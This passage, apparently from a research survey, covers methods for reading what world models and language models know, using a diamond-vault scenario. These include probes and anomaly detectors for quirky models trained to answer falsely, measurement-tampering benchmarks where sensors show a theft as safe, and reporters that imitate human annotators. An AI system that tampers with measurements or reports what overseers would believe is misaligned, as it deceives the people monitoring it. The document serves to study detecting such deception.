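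Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful behaviour without reading the answer. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged inputs whose probe outputs lay far from its centre. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. The detector did worst on the datasets where fine-tuning had hardly changed Bob's answers, so it was probably not just reacting to his name. The detector needs only probe outputs and a set of trusted cases, so researchers could also apply it to a world model.

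A quirky model differs from the SmartVault's predictor in that its output is false, whereas the predictor's video is accurate.

### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets in which measurements can look right while the outcome is wrong. One is a Python version of the diamond vault, where the vault is a list that at first contains a diamond. A protector and a robber then each run a few lines of code, which may add, remove or replace objects. Three measurements record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A language model learns to predict these measurements from the code.

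In one example, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the description. The robber then removes the diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive because all three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone. In a real positive, the diamond is still there.

The trusted set contains 5,000 programs, half of them with the diamond still in the vault. Its programs use only 29 easy kinds of action, which never produce a positive measurement without a diamond. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that also use 76 harder kinds. Real positives make up 40% of this set and fake positives 10%, so the diamond is missing in a fifth of the programs that look safe.

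A detector may learn from the measurements in both sets and the true labels in the trusted set, but not from the true labels in the untrusted set. It is evaluated by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A detector that only checks whether all the measurements are positive gives real and fake positives the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A human simulator that looked only at the measurements would also have an AUROC of 0.5.

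Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach maximum performance. On the vault programs, a model fine-tuned with the true labels for the untrusted set easily learned to tell real from fake, so the difficulty lay in learning to do this from trusted cases alone.

Mallen and colleagues consider this benchmark less like overseeing a capable model, because nobody trained the correct answers into the language models. This may be an advantage for the SmartVault, because its predictor also learns only to predict observations. The owner needs to find out, among other things, whether the predictor represents the diamond at all. The benchmark's structure doesn't require language, since robot actions could replace the programs and sensor readings could replace the measurements.

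### Physics inside video encoders

Joseph and colleagues used probes to find where certain physical properties become readable in video encoders. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, a probe that distinguishes possible from impossible videos performs near chance in the early layers, then rises sharply to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network. Performance peaks in the middle layers and declines towards the output. The largest VideoMAE v2 shows a similar rise, but the smaller versions do not reliably do so.

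In the videos of the rolling ball, speed is readable from the earliest layers, while direction becomes readable only at the same one-third point. Among the control tasks, detecting shuffled frames follows the same pattern, but counting objects and classifying photographs do not, so not every kind of information becomes more readable at that depth.

In the layers around this point, the researchers then changed the attention weights, which determine how much each patch's activations depend on those of other patches. They set the weights between nearby patches to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured what the probes could still decode.

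| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches in space | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 step in time | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

A probe can read the direction of movement almost as well after either kind of local attention is removed, but removing both nearly eliminates this ability. Classification of photographs hardly changes, so the damage is specific to information about movement. The experiment shows that the encoder needs at least one kind of local attention to compute direction, but it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses direction in its predictions, because the outcome is again a probe score.

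One of their tests resembles the problem of unlabelled cases. They trained a direction probe on one half of the frame and tested it on the other. The probe generalised well only from layers about one-third of the way through the model onwards. In earlier layers, a probe could be accurate where it had labels and fail elsewhere in the same picture. The two halves of a frame differ less than a genuine scene and a faked one do, but the choice of layer already matters.

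A probe for one physical property may also be of little use for detecting another. The activation directions that represent motion overlap by only 7–13% with those that separate possible from impossible videos, about as much as random directions would. An owner with good probes for the position and speed of everything in the vault might still need separate labels to train a probe for "something is wrong here".

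All these probes read the latent states of an encoder that has received the whole clip. The SmartVault's owner would have to read predicted latent states, which the model computes only from earlier footage and a plan, before the events happen.

### Knowledge in video diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single latent state for a given video, because it produces the video from random noise in many small steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity v, the direction in which to move the current code Z. To study an existing video, Esmati and colleagues ran the steps backwards:

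Z (earlier) = Z (later) − step size × v

They took 100 steps from the finished video back to noise and fitted a separate linear probe for each block of the network at each point. The 81.3% for WAN is the average accuracy over all its blocks at the halfway point, on IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel. The best single block reached 88.9%. All of the encoders compared, including the larger V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoders, had lower average accuracy than the three diffusion models.

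The comparison partly reflects averaging accuracy across layers. If the first third of an encoder's layers are at chance and the rest are at 85%, the average is about 73%, close to the 71.4% that Esmati and colleagues report for the large V-JEPA 2.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the number of backward steps used to recover the code. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered code still reproduced the video with little loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. A researcher who checked the code only by its reconstruction could have concluded from the lower accuracy that the model contained little physical information.

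The paper subtitled *When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show* argues that the internal signal exists even when a model's own videos break physical laws. However, its main accuracies come from benchmark videos fed into the models. They show that a model can represent someone else's impossible video differently from a possible one. A more direct test of hidden knowledge would be to check whether a probe flags a model's own faulty videos while the model is generating them.

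In another experiment, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time during generation and used the probes to judge how plausible the resulting video was. WAN was most sensitive to noise in roughly the third to fifth blocks, but the probes worked best on the 22nd. The best block for reading a property may therefore be far from the blocks where interference most affects the output.

### What training leaves readable

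A probe can recover a fact only if the model has retained it. Tan and colleagues examined this in PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object's mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes, but it always looks the same. Stiffness hardly affects how the object moves and mainly changes the peak force on the finger.

All the models below predict their own future latent states, and some also predict future sensor readings.

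| Inputs | Sensor readings predicted | Stiffness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger position and speed | None | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 |
| Images, touch, finger position and speed | Touch, finger position and speed | 0.50 |

Stiffness was readable from models that had to predict touch, but not from those that only received it as an input. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the raw recordings reached 0.78, so the information was available to the models that received touch. Tan and colleagues attribute the result to training that minimises squared error. The best prediction under this error is the average outcome given what the model has represented, so representing a property reduces the error only if the property changes that average.

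The SmartVault's predictor may not have to represent the theft. To forecast the false picture, it has to represent something about what is in front of the camera. But if the real diamond's absence never affects any reading it has to predict, training does not reward keeping track of the diamond. A probe for the diamond might then fail because the model has discarded that information. Training the predictor to forecast more sensors, such as a scale under the pedestal, could make the diamond's presence easier for a probe to detect.

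Predicting further ahead had a similar effect in PokeWorld. In one setting, a model that predicted only the next step gave an R² of 0.05 for the object's position and 0.11 for its velocity. Predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. A model that learns to predict one frame at a time may therefore encode little information about a theft that becomes visible only much later.

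Information can also be readable from a model that doesn't use it correctly in its predictions. Tan and colleagues trained one model with extra targets that made the drag on a gliding object almost perfectly readable, yet the model wrongly predicted that the object would glide further when drag was higher. Another model's predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, although a linear probe read drag less well from it. A probe score, whether high or low, therefore does not establish whether a model has latent knowledge in the sense of information it uses.

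### A language model as the reporter

A probe answers one question. A language model attached to the latent states could answer many, and V-JEPA 2's developers built such a system for video question answering. A small network, the projector, converts the encoder's outputs into vectors that the language model can take in alongside the words of a question. The training has three stages:

1. Train the projector on images with captions.
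2. Train the full model on questions about images.
3. Continue training on video captions and questions about videos.

The largest version used an 8-billion-parameter language model and 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. It scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, which uses questions about video to test memory, physics and other skills. In a smaller comparison with frozen encoders, V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven benchmarks, versus 49.1% for the best of three image encoders. Adding language only after a video encoder is trained can therefore still give access to much of what it represents.

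This architecture is close to the SmartVault reporter's, but the training data differ. The vault owner's labels would include clumsy attempts at tampering. V-JEPA 2's data resemble those of *PerceptionLM*, which combined existing open datasets, synthetic samples and human labels. These data mostly describe what images and videos show, and nothing in this kind of data specifically rewards an answer about something the footage hides.

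Such a system could therefore learn to simulate the annotator. The annotator and the encoder receive the same footage, so "what is happening" and "what an annotator would write about this footage" have the same answer in nearly every example. Using a language model also makes the human simulator easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues counted building a model of human reasoning as part of what the reporter must learn, but a language model has already learned much of that from human text. It has also learned human concepts, which a direct translator needs too, but a direct translator must still learn how those concepts relate to the world model's latent states.

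The benchmark scores can't show which kind of reporter the training produced, because people can answer the questions by watching the videos. An experimenter using such a system for elicitation would at least keep the world model frozen. If training also changes the encoder, an answer may reflect what the encoder learned from the question-answering data instead of what it had learned from prediction.

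Models can also map language to latent states. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that turns an instruction into a series of latent states to aim for. It learns these from encoded frames of demonstrations, so an instruction to keep the diamond safe could produce the encoding of a picture in which the diamond looks safe.

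### Translating activations into text

LatentQA and activation oracles train a language model to take another language model's activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences. The training examples combine activations with questions and answers about the text that produced them. For example, if a prompt gave the model being studied a persona, the experimenter knows the persona and can train the other model to name it from the activations alone.

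A version for world models would need sentences about latent states. A short program could write sentences such as "the screen is in front of the camera" or "the diamond is outside the room" from a simulator's record of the scene, and pair each one with the latent state at that moment. Unlike an annotator's caption, these sentences could describe things the camera does not show. The experimenter would also need a projector like V-JEPA 2's, because the second language model has not been trained on anything like a world model's latent states. When both models handle text, the second can be a copy of the first, so it already works with similar activations.

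A language model is far more powerful than a linear probe, so it could work out an answer that the world model never represented. An experimenter could check for this by training the same language model on the raw frames and actions, with the same sentences, and comparing its answers with those it gives when trained on the latent states. The results would suggest that the world model had contributed something only if the answers from the latent states were more accurate.

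### The missing test on a world model

Joseph and colleagues, Esmati and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all tested world models or video models, but none trained a probe on scenes that a person could check and then tested it on scenes where the camera shows something false. Roger and colleagues' benchmark does this for language models. A small simulation would be enough to run the same kind of test on a world model.

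Imagine a room that contains a diamond, a camera and a robot arm. The arm can put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and it can try to take the diamond either in plain view or behind the screen. An attempt succeeds only if the arm reaches the place where the diamond was standing. The experiment would then take these steps:

1. Train a world model on the frames and actions of all kinds of episode, without labels. In some episodes the screen later falls over, so that predicting the frames sometimes depends on whether the diamond is still there.
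2. Fit a probe to latent states from episodes without a screen, half of them with the diamond gone. A person watching would give the same labels as the simulator.
3. Test the probe on episodes in which the screen is up and the picture shows a diamond. The real diamond is behind the screen in half of them and gone in the other half.
4. Calculate the AUROC for ranking the rooms with a diamond above those without one.

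The current frame is the same in both halves of the test, so the probe has to read a latent state that depends on earlier frames and actions. A probe that has learned to detect a picture of a diamond scores 0.5, which is chance. The test needs failed attempts to take the diamond, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting that the arm had made a taking movement. A linear probe on the raw frames and actions would show whether such a shortcut remained. The other controls would be a probe on an untrained network and a probe trained on shuffled labels.

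A further probe, trained with the true labels on other episodes with a screen, shows how much a linear probe could have found. The two scores together allow these conclusions:

| Probe trained with the screen | Probe trained without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The latent state does not contain the fact in a form that a linear probe can read |
| High | Near 0.5 | The probe learned the picture instead of the diamond |
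| High | High | The probe tracks the diamond through this kind of tampering |

If the scores were 0.90 and 0.70, for instance, the probe trained without the screen would have achieved half of the possible improvement over guessing. This would take little compute. Tan and colleagues trained each of their models, with about 5 million parameters, on 4,000 short episodes in about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

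If the probe learned to report only what the current picture shows, the experimenter could add labelled episodes in which the diamond rolls behind a pillar, out of the camera's view. Training on these episodes would penalise that probe, but not one that tracks what an observer believes, because an observer who saw the diamond roll there knows that it is still in the room. Separating a probe that tracks beliefs from an honest one would take labelled episodes in which the observer is wrong, such as thefts that the experimenter stages behind a screen.

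## Tests of consistency and surprise in the model's own predictions

Labels are hardest to get for scenes an observer would misjudge, but one check on a world model doesn't need them. The latent state the model predicts should agree with the one it encodes when the next observation arrives. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead compares a sentence with its negation, because a sentence has no later state to compare it with. The world-model check also doesn't need a reporter, unlike the penalties on inconsistent answers that Christiano and colleagues considered.

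A consistency test uses ordinary recordings and treats disagreement between the two latent states as evidence that the model is wrong, while a surprise test uses an unusual recording and treats disagreement as a sign that something strange has happened. Both tests measure prediction error, so a large value alone does not show whether the model is wrong or the event is unusual.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

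Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state of the environment and T(s, a) the state that follows it after action a. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and f the learned dynamics. The conditions are:

a. Prediction and encoding agree: f(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state and action.

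b. The encoding loses nothing: different states always have different latent states.

Testing whether the encoding loses anything takes the true states, which usually means a simulator.

Their measure of agreement is latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode, receives the recorded actions, and predicts H steps ahead without any further observations. If ẑ is the predicted latent state at step H and z is the one encoded from the actual observations, then

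LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − average z)²

where the sums run over all episodes and all entries of the latent state. A faithful model scores 100% at every H. A model that always predicted the average would score 0, and a worse one would have a negative score.

Suppose one entry has the encoded values 1, 2 and 3 in three episodes, and the model predicted 1.1, 1.8 and 3.1. The squared errors add up to 0.06 and the squared deviations to 2, so the LRC is 97%. A second entry has the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the model predicted 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. These predictions are worse than guessing the average, but the combined LRC is still 94%, because the second entry varies so little. If the diamond's presence makes only a small difference to the latent state, a model could predict that difference badly and still get a high LRC.

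A collapsed representation, which keeps only the small part of the state that is easy to predict, can also have a high LRC. A vault model whose latent state contained only the camera's angle could score 100%, because the motor commands determine the angle, but it would have no information about the diamond. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fit probes to measure how much of the true state the latent state retains.

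### Three models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole upright. In CartPole, a cart has to do the same by moving along a rail, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. They trained each model on each task with images and, separately, with the simulator's state variables, using four random seeds per combination. They then collected 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions and ran one rollout from the start of each episode. Their probes were small neural networks.

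In most conditions, the probes read positions with an error of 0–7% of the shuffled-target baseline. Velocities had errors of 3–22% and were much harder to read from models trained on images than from those trained on state variables. A single image shows the pole's position but not its velocity, which a model has to infer from several frames.

These are some of the results on CartPole:

| Model and input | LRC at 10 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
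|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, state variables | 95.2% | 2.3% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, state variables | 97.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, single images plus true velocities | 79.5% | 1.8% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, state variables | 100.0% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, three images | 96.7% | 10.2% | 151 |
| LeWorldModel, three images plus true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% | 178 |
| LeWorldModel, single images | 79.4% | 130.4% | 171 |

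TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards with poor rollouts. The version of TD-MPC2 that received single images and velocities earned almost as much reward as the one trained on state variables, although its LRC fell to 5.0% by step 30. Both systems learn a controller together with the world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the controller may compensate for errors in the dynamics, or that training on one task allows shortcuts. A system's success at its task is therefore not enough to establish that its latent rollouts are accurate.

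LeWorldModel has no learned controller, so its plans depend entirely on its rollouts. With images as input, it had an LRC of 96.7% at 10 steps but earned a reward of only 151. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so a model that is accurate for 10 may still plan badly.

The version of LeWorldModel that received single images had an LRC of 79.4%, even though a probe on its latent states predicted velocity less accurately than the shuffled-target baseline. The LRC may be high partly because each rollout starts with the pole nearly at rest, where the missing velocity matters least. Even so, a model can make fairly consistent predictions without tracking an important variable.

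In another CartPole experiment, the models received the complete state, including velocities, after it had passed through up to three layers of an invertible function. This scrambled the variables without removing information. LeWorldModel solved the task with no layers or one layer, but failed with two or three. Identifiability proofs show that, under certain assumptions, the original variables can be recovered after passing through an invertible function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that their experiments may violate those assumptions, or that practical implementations don't fully match the theory.

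All three tasks are simple and deterministic. The failures show that control can succeed when the model is inaccurate, but not how often larger models fail in the same way.

### Perfect probes and wrong dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also built a synthetic version of CartPole that contains no learned model. A planner uses the simulator's state variables as its latent state and the simulator's rules as its dynamics. They then added random noise to the predicted transitions. The encoding is still exact, so a probe recovers every variable with an R² of 1 at any noise level, but the LRC and the reward both fall as noise is added.

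In a second version, the dynamics are exact and the noise is in the encoder. Small errors in the encoded state then grow over the rollout, so the LRC collapses even though the probes remain accurate and the reward can stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't show whether the encoder or the dynamics caused it, and the underlying error may be too small to affect the plan.

The SmartVault's owner has to apply a probe to predicted states, which may be wrong even if the probe reads encoded states perfectly. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied their probes to predicted states on CartPole, the readings from all three image-based models diverged from the actual motion within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. The owner could use LRC to help judge how many steps ahead the probe's readings are worth using.

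### Possible and impossible videos

Surprise tests come from developmental psychology, where researchers call them violation-of-expectation tests. An infant sees two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible, and the researchers compare how long the infant looks at each. In the impossible scene, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear.

For video models, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, replaced looking time with prediction error. They tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, as follows:

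1. Take a short window of the video, usually 16 frames, and encode the first few frames.
2. Predict the encodings of the remaining frames.
3. Encode the actual frames and measure their distance from the prediction. This distance is the surprise.
4. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat until the end of the video.
5. Average the surprise over all windows. In each pair, the video with the higher average counts as the impossible one.

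V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which are both simulated benchmarks, and in 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Random guessing would score 50%. VideoMAE v2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models from 2024 that had to identify the impossible video in words.

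The results varied with the kind of violation. On IntPhys, a smaller version of V-JEPA reached 85.7% when objects appeared or vanished, while untrained networks reached 51.4%. On GRASP, the same model did not do significantly better than untrained networks when an object changed colour, passed through another or failed to move after a collision.

The matched pairs make the task easier because the two videos share everything except the violation. A vault owner would have only one recording, with no untampered version to compare it with. Garrido and colleagues also scored single videos, using the highest surprise in each video instead of the average. The table gives the error rates of their largest model on the private IntPhys test set. The rate for single videos is one minus the AUROC, so guessing gives 50% in both columns.

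| Violation | Matched pairs | Single videos |
|---|---|---|
| Object appears or vanishes, in view | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Object appears or vanishes, behind a screen | 0.6% | 28.1% |
| Object jumps along its path, in view | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Object jumps along its path, behind a screen | 0.2% | 43.9% |

Hidden violations in single videos were hard for people too, with error rates of 30% and 47%. But surprise works worst on hidden events in single videos, and a theft behind a screen is such an event.

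Some of these results also depended on labels. For GRASP and InfLevel-lab, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best accuracy on each property, which requires knowing the correct answers. When they used the same number throughout, V-JEPA's accuracy fell slightly.

### What else changes the prediction error

Prediction error measures how hard the next frames were to predict, and frames can be hard to predict for reasons other than an impossible event. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tried to separate these reasons in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. In their main experiment, a simulated sphere falls towards either a solid platform or a gap in the platform, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. They rendered 256 variations of the scene and measured V-JEPA 2's prediction error.

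| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The average error was higher for stopping in both settings, by 0.0069 over the gap, where stopping was impossible, and by 0.0067 on the solid platform, where the other video was the impossible one. A benchmark that contained only the gap would have suggested that the model understood support.

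Hristov and colleagues then chose an error threshold on 24 separate variations and used it to classify the 256 test variations. Accuracy, with possible and impossible videos weighted equally, was 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% on the solid platform, for an average of 53.9%. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of possible videos and missed about 23% of impossible ones. If these rates held in a vault where 10 of 1,000 events were violations, the owner would get about 690 alarms, about 8 of them correct.

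Other controls changed the prediction error without any violation. On 192 videos of colliding objects and similar events, repeating one frame for the whole clip raised the average error, even though nothing moved. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. In both controls, the encoder processed the whole clip before the model made its prediction, so they don't test forecasting from earlier frames alone.

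Colour also affected LeWorldModel. In a surprise test by Maes and colleagues, suddenly moving an object to a random place raised the prediction error significantly in three environments, while suddenly changing its colour had a weaker, non-significant effect. Hristov and colleagues tested the released model on 256 episodes of Push-T. In 233 of them, the error was higher when the block was coloured blue, like the agent, than when it was given an equally large colour change to orange. In LeWorldModel and two other models, shifting an object's hue raised the average error more than giving the model the reverse of the actual action.

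The reversed actions raised the error in all three models, so their predictions depend on the action. This check is useful for a planner, which could not compare plans using a model that predicted the same outcome for every action.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, examined where in the video prediction error occurs by measuring it over the whole picture and then only in the patches where the possible and impossible videos differ. For an early training stage of a V-JEPA model trained on video from young children's head-mounted cameras, the two measures gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the whole-picture verdict was correct, and it came from error outside the violation. In the other 24, only the local verdict was correct, because averaging over the whole picture hid the local signal. Measuring error locally did not always improve accuracy,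 and finding the right patches requires object masks for both videos.

Easy violations can also make a surprise test look better than it is. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) compares two models on outdoor robot footage. Both detected altered clips too accurately for accuracy to distinguish them, so the paper compares the gap in each model's error between altered and normal clips.

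Hristov and colleagues conclude that a model's prediction error may not reliably measure physical surprise, even if the model represents physical information and responds to incorrect actions. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 provides weak evidence that the model represents physical information. It distinguished possible from impossible videos with 57.9% accuracy on IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys. Their platform experiment covers one type of scene with a few cameras and colours, so it doesn't rule out a useful surprise detector for a particular building. The detector's owner would have to measure its false alarms and misses there, using events with known outcomes.

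### A theft that the model predicts

If the SmartVault carries out the plan with the false picture, the predictor forecasts correctly, so surprise is low and the rollout is consistent even though the diamond is gone. A visitor walking into view would probably cause more surprise, since Garrido and colleagues found that surprise spikes when objects enter a scene.

Surprise also can't help the owner choose a plan, because measuring it takes an actual observation and the owner has to accept or reject the plan before anything has happened. Surprise might still reveal a broken camera, or an outside thief whose tampering the predictor did not foresee.

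To get a signal before the plan runs, the owner could train a weaker model only on footage without tampering, give it the planned actions, and compare its forecast with the main predictor's. If the weaker model can predict the effect of the steps that remove the diamond, it will forecast an empty pedestal while the main predictor forecasts a diamond. The disagreement would flag the plan without labels. But if the weaker model can't predict a plan's effects, the comparison might miss a theft or flag a harmless plan.

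Recordings that later reveal what happened to the diamond could show whether a model keeps track of it at all. The proposed probe experiment already includes episodes in which the screen later falls over. A model that has kept track of the diamond should have a lower prediction error when the screen falls than one that represents only the picture. The recording shows the answer, so nobody has to label the hidden part. As in the probe experiment, the outcome must not be predictable from a simpler feature of the actions.

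A low error at that moment would be evidence that the model had the information while the screen was up, but would not show which part of the latent state contained it. LRC can't show this either, because it depends only on squared distances, which an unknown rotation leaves unchanged.

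## Editing the latent state and watching the prediction change

An experimenter can test whether a model uses part of its latent state to represent a fact by changing that part and running the model forward. If the part represents whether the diamond is present, changing it to "absent" should alter later predictions as if someone had taken the diamond. Probing alone can't show that the model uses the fact.

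The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a direction w in the latent state, usually the weights of a linear probe scaled to length 1.
2. Run the model on a recording up to some moment, which gives a latent state z.
3. Replace z with z + αw, where α sets the size and sign of the change.
4. Continue the rollout from the new state, with the same actions as before.
5. Compare the new predictions with the old ones, and check whether they differ in the way they should if the fact had changed.

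In the earlier example, the latent state is two numbers that average (3, 1) with a diamond in the room and (1, 1) without one. The direction is (1, 0), and α = −2 turns a typical "diamond" state into a typical "no diamond" state. With α = −20 the result would be (−17, 1), which is unlike anything the model produced in training, so its predictions from that state would mean little.

The comparison in step 5 can separate two probes that agree on every ordinary scene. Suppose a screen with a picture of the diamond stands in front of the camera, the real diamond is behind it, and the remaining actions pull the screen down. One probe reads whether the picture shows a diamond, and the other reads whether the diamond is on its pedestal. Pushing each reading towards "no diamond" should have these effects:

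| Reading edited | Predicted frames with the screen up | Predicted frame once the screen is down |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shows a diamond | The diamond disappears from the picture | Diamond on the pedestal |
| Diamond is on the pedestal | No change | Empty pedestal |

A person can check which predicted frames change without knowing what was behind the screen. If the diamond was already gone, editing the latent state to reverse the second reading should make a diamond appear in the predicted frames when the screen comes down.

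In a room this simple, the owner could skip the edit, add an action that pulls down the screen, and look at the predicted frame. The edit is still worth doing because it tests the probe, which the owner may need when a plan involves tampering that no known action would expose.

Most studies take the direction of the edit from a probe trained on labels, so the edit tests an existing interpretation of the latent state and does not supply a new one. The test also needs a control, because a large enough edit in any direction will disturb the predictions. An edit along the probe's direction should have a larger or more specific effect than an edit of the same size in a random direction.

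### Othello and chess

Othello-GPT is an early example of a sequence model without natural language whose internal board researchers could read and edit. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on transcripts of the board game Othello. The model learned to predict moves without being trained to represent the board. Li's team and Nanda and colleagues (2023) argued that the board state a probe reads from such a model causally affects what the model does, according to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026).

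Othello suits this test because its rules determine what an edit should do. Suppose the first square of a row is empty, the second holds a white disc and the third a black one. Black may play on the first square because this traps the white disc between two black ones. If an edit turns the white disc black, the move is no longer legal along that row. A model that uses its internal board should then stop predicting the move, unless another line makes it legal.

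*MetaOthello* (2026) trained small transformers on several variants of Othello at once. Probes trained on one variant could edit the board state of a second variant nearly as well as probes trained on the second. Where two games differed only in how their moves were encoded, a single rotation turned one game's representations into the other's. A set of labels may therefore work for more than one environment if the environments share enough structure.

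Balogh and Jelasity found much weaker effects in chess. They trained 24 models on six collections of games and fitted a linear probe to read the board from each model's last layer. They then played against the models, choosing legal moves that increased the probe's error, rather than editing activations. If a model relied on the board that the probe reads, raising the probe's error should have led the model to make illegal moves.

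One of the models learned to predict the next move from 10 million random games. It made an illegal move in 54% of games under the attack on the probe, 67% under random legal moves, and 97% under an attack that searched directly for illegal replies. Of the illegal moves that followed the attack on the probe, 86% were also illegal on the board the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the extracted board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

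But their probes read the last layer, just before the output. Earlier layers might have already used a representation of the board to select the move, leaving a copy in the last layer that no longer affected the choice. Editing the middle layers would test this.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent has no separate world model, but it repeats its internal computation three times before each move, and the paper examines whether it uses this computation to plan.

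For each layer, the agent keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two properties of a square from these numbers: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A probe for one square has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it can't do much computation of its own.

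Bush and colleagues ran the agent to the end of each episode and recorded what it did, so no person had to write the labels. The probes were far more accurate than probes on the raw board. When they drew the probes' readings for all the squares as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some cases the agent began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one before moving.

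The team then edited the plan inside the network, and the agent formed and carried out the plan they had chosen. This suggests that the representation helped cause the agent's behavior rather than merely reflecting a decision made elsewhere. It is stronger evidence than a change in a probe's score because the outcome was a sequence of moves on the board.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how a similar Sokoban network stores its plan. The paper reports that particular channels, each holding one number per square, correspond to directions of movement. A high value at a square means a box there will get pushed in that channel's direction. If one channel alone carries this information, an experimenter could add a push to the plan by changing a single number.

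Labels taken from later events would also work for a vault, as long as the recording eventually shows those events. A theft that no camera records would produce no such label. Sokoban doesn't have this problem, because the agent observes the whole board.

### Moving the ball in Breakout

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes and edits to two world models of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, much as a language model receives text in pieces, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND is a diffusion model that generates the next frame. The labels came from the game's memory, which records where everything is. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the best linear probes had these R² values:

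| Property | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the score are as easy to read from the pixels as from the models, so those results don't show that either model computed anything. The results for the ball are more informative, but the part of IRIS that compresses single frames already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so the transformer that predicts added only 0.02.

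Zhang then shifted the latent state at the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers along the probe directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of about 0.97 for each of the two ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses its representations of the ball and paddle.

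A correlation of that size is weak evidence, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift for small shifts in almost any direction. For example, shifts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a correlation of 0.96 with divergences proportional to their squares (0, 1, 4, 9 and 16). The divergences in the study were small, at 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle with a shift of 40, so a random direction might well have given a similar correlation, and Zhang reports no control using random directions.

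The effect size would be more useful with something to compare it to. The paddle edit had about 16 times the effect of the ball edit, and Zhang suggests this is because IRIS relies more on the paddle's position. But a shift of 40 may also be a much larger change in the paddle reading than in the ball reading.

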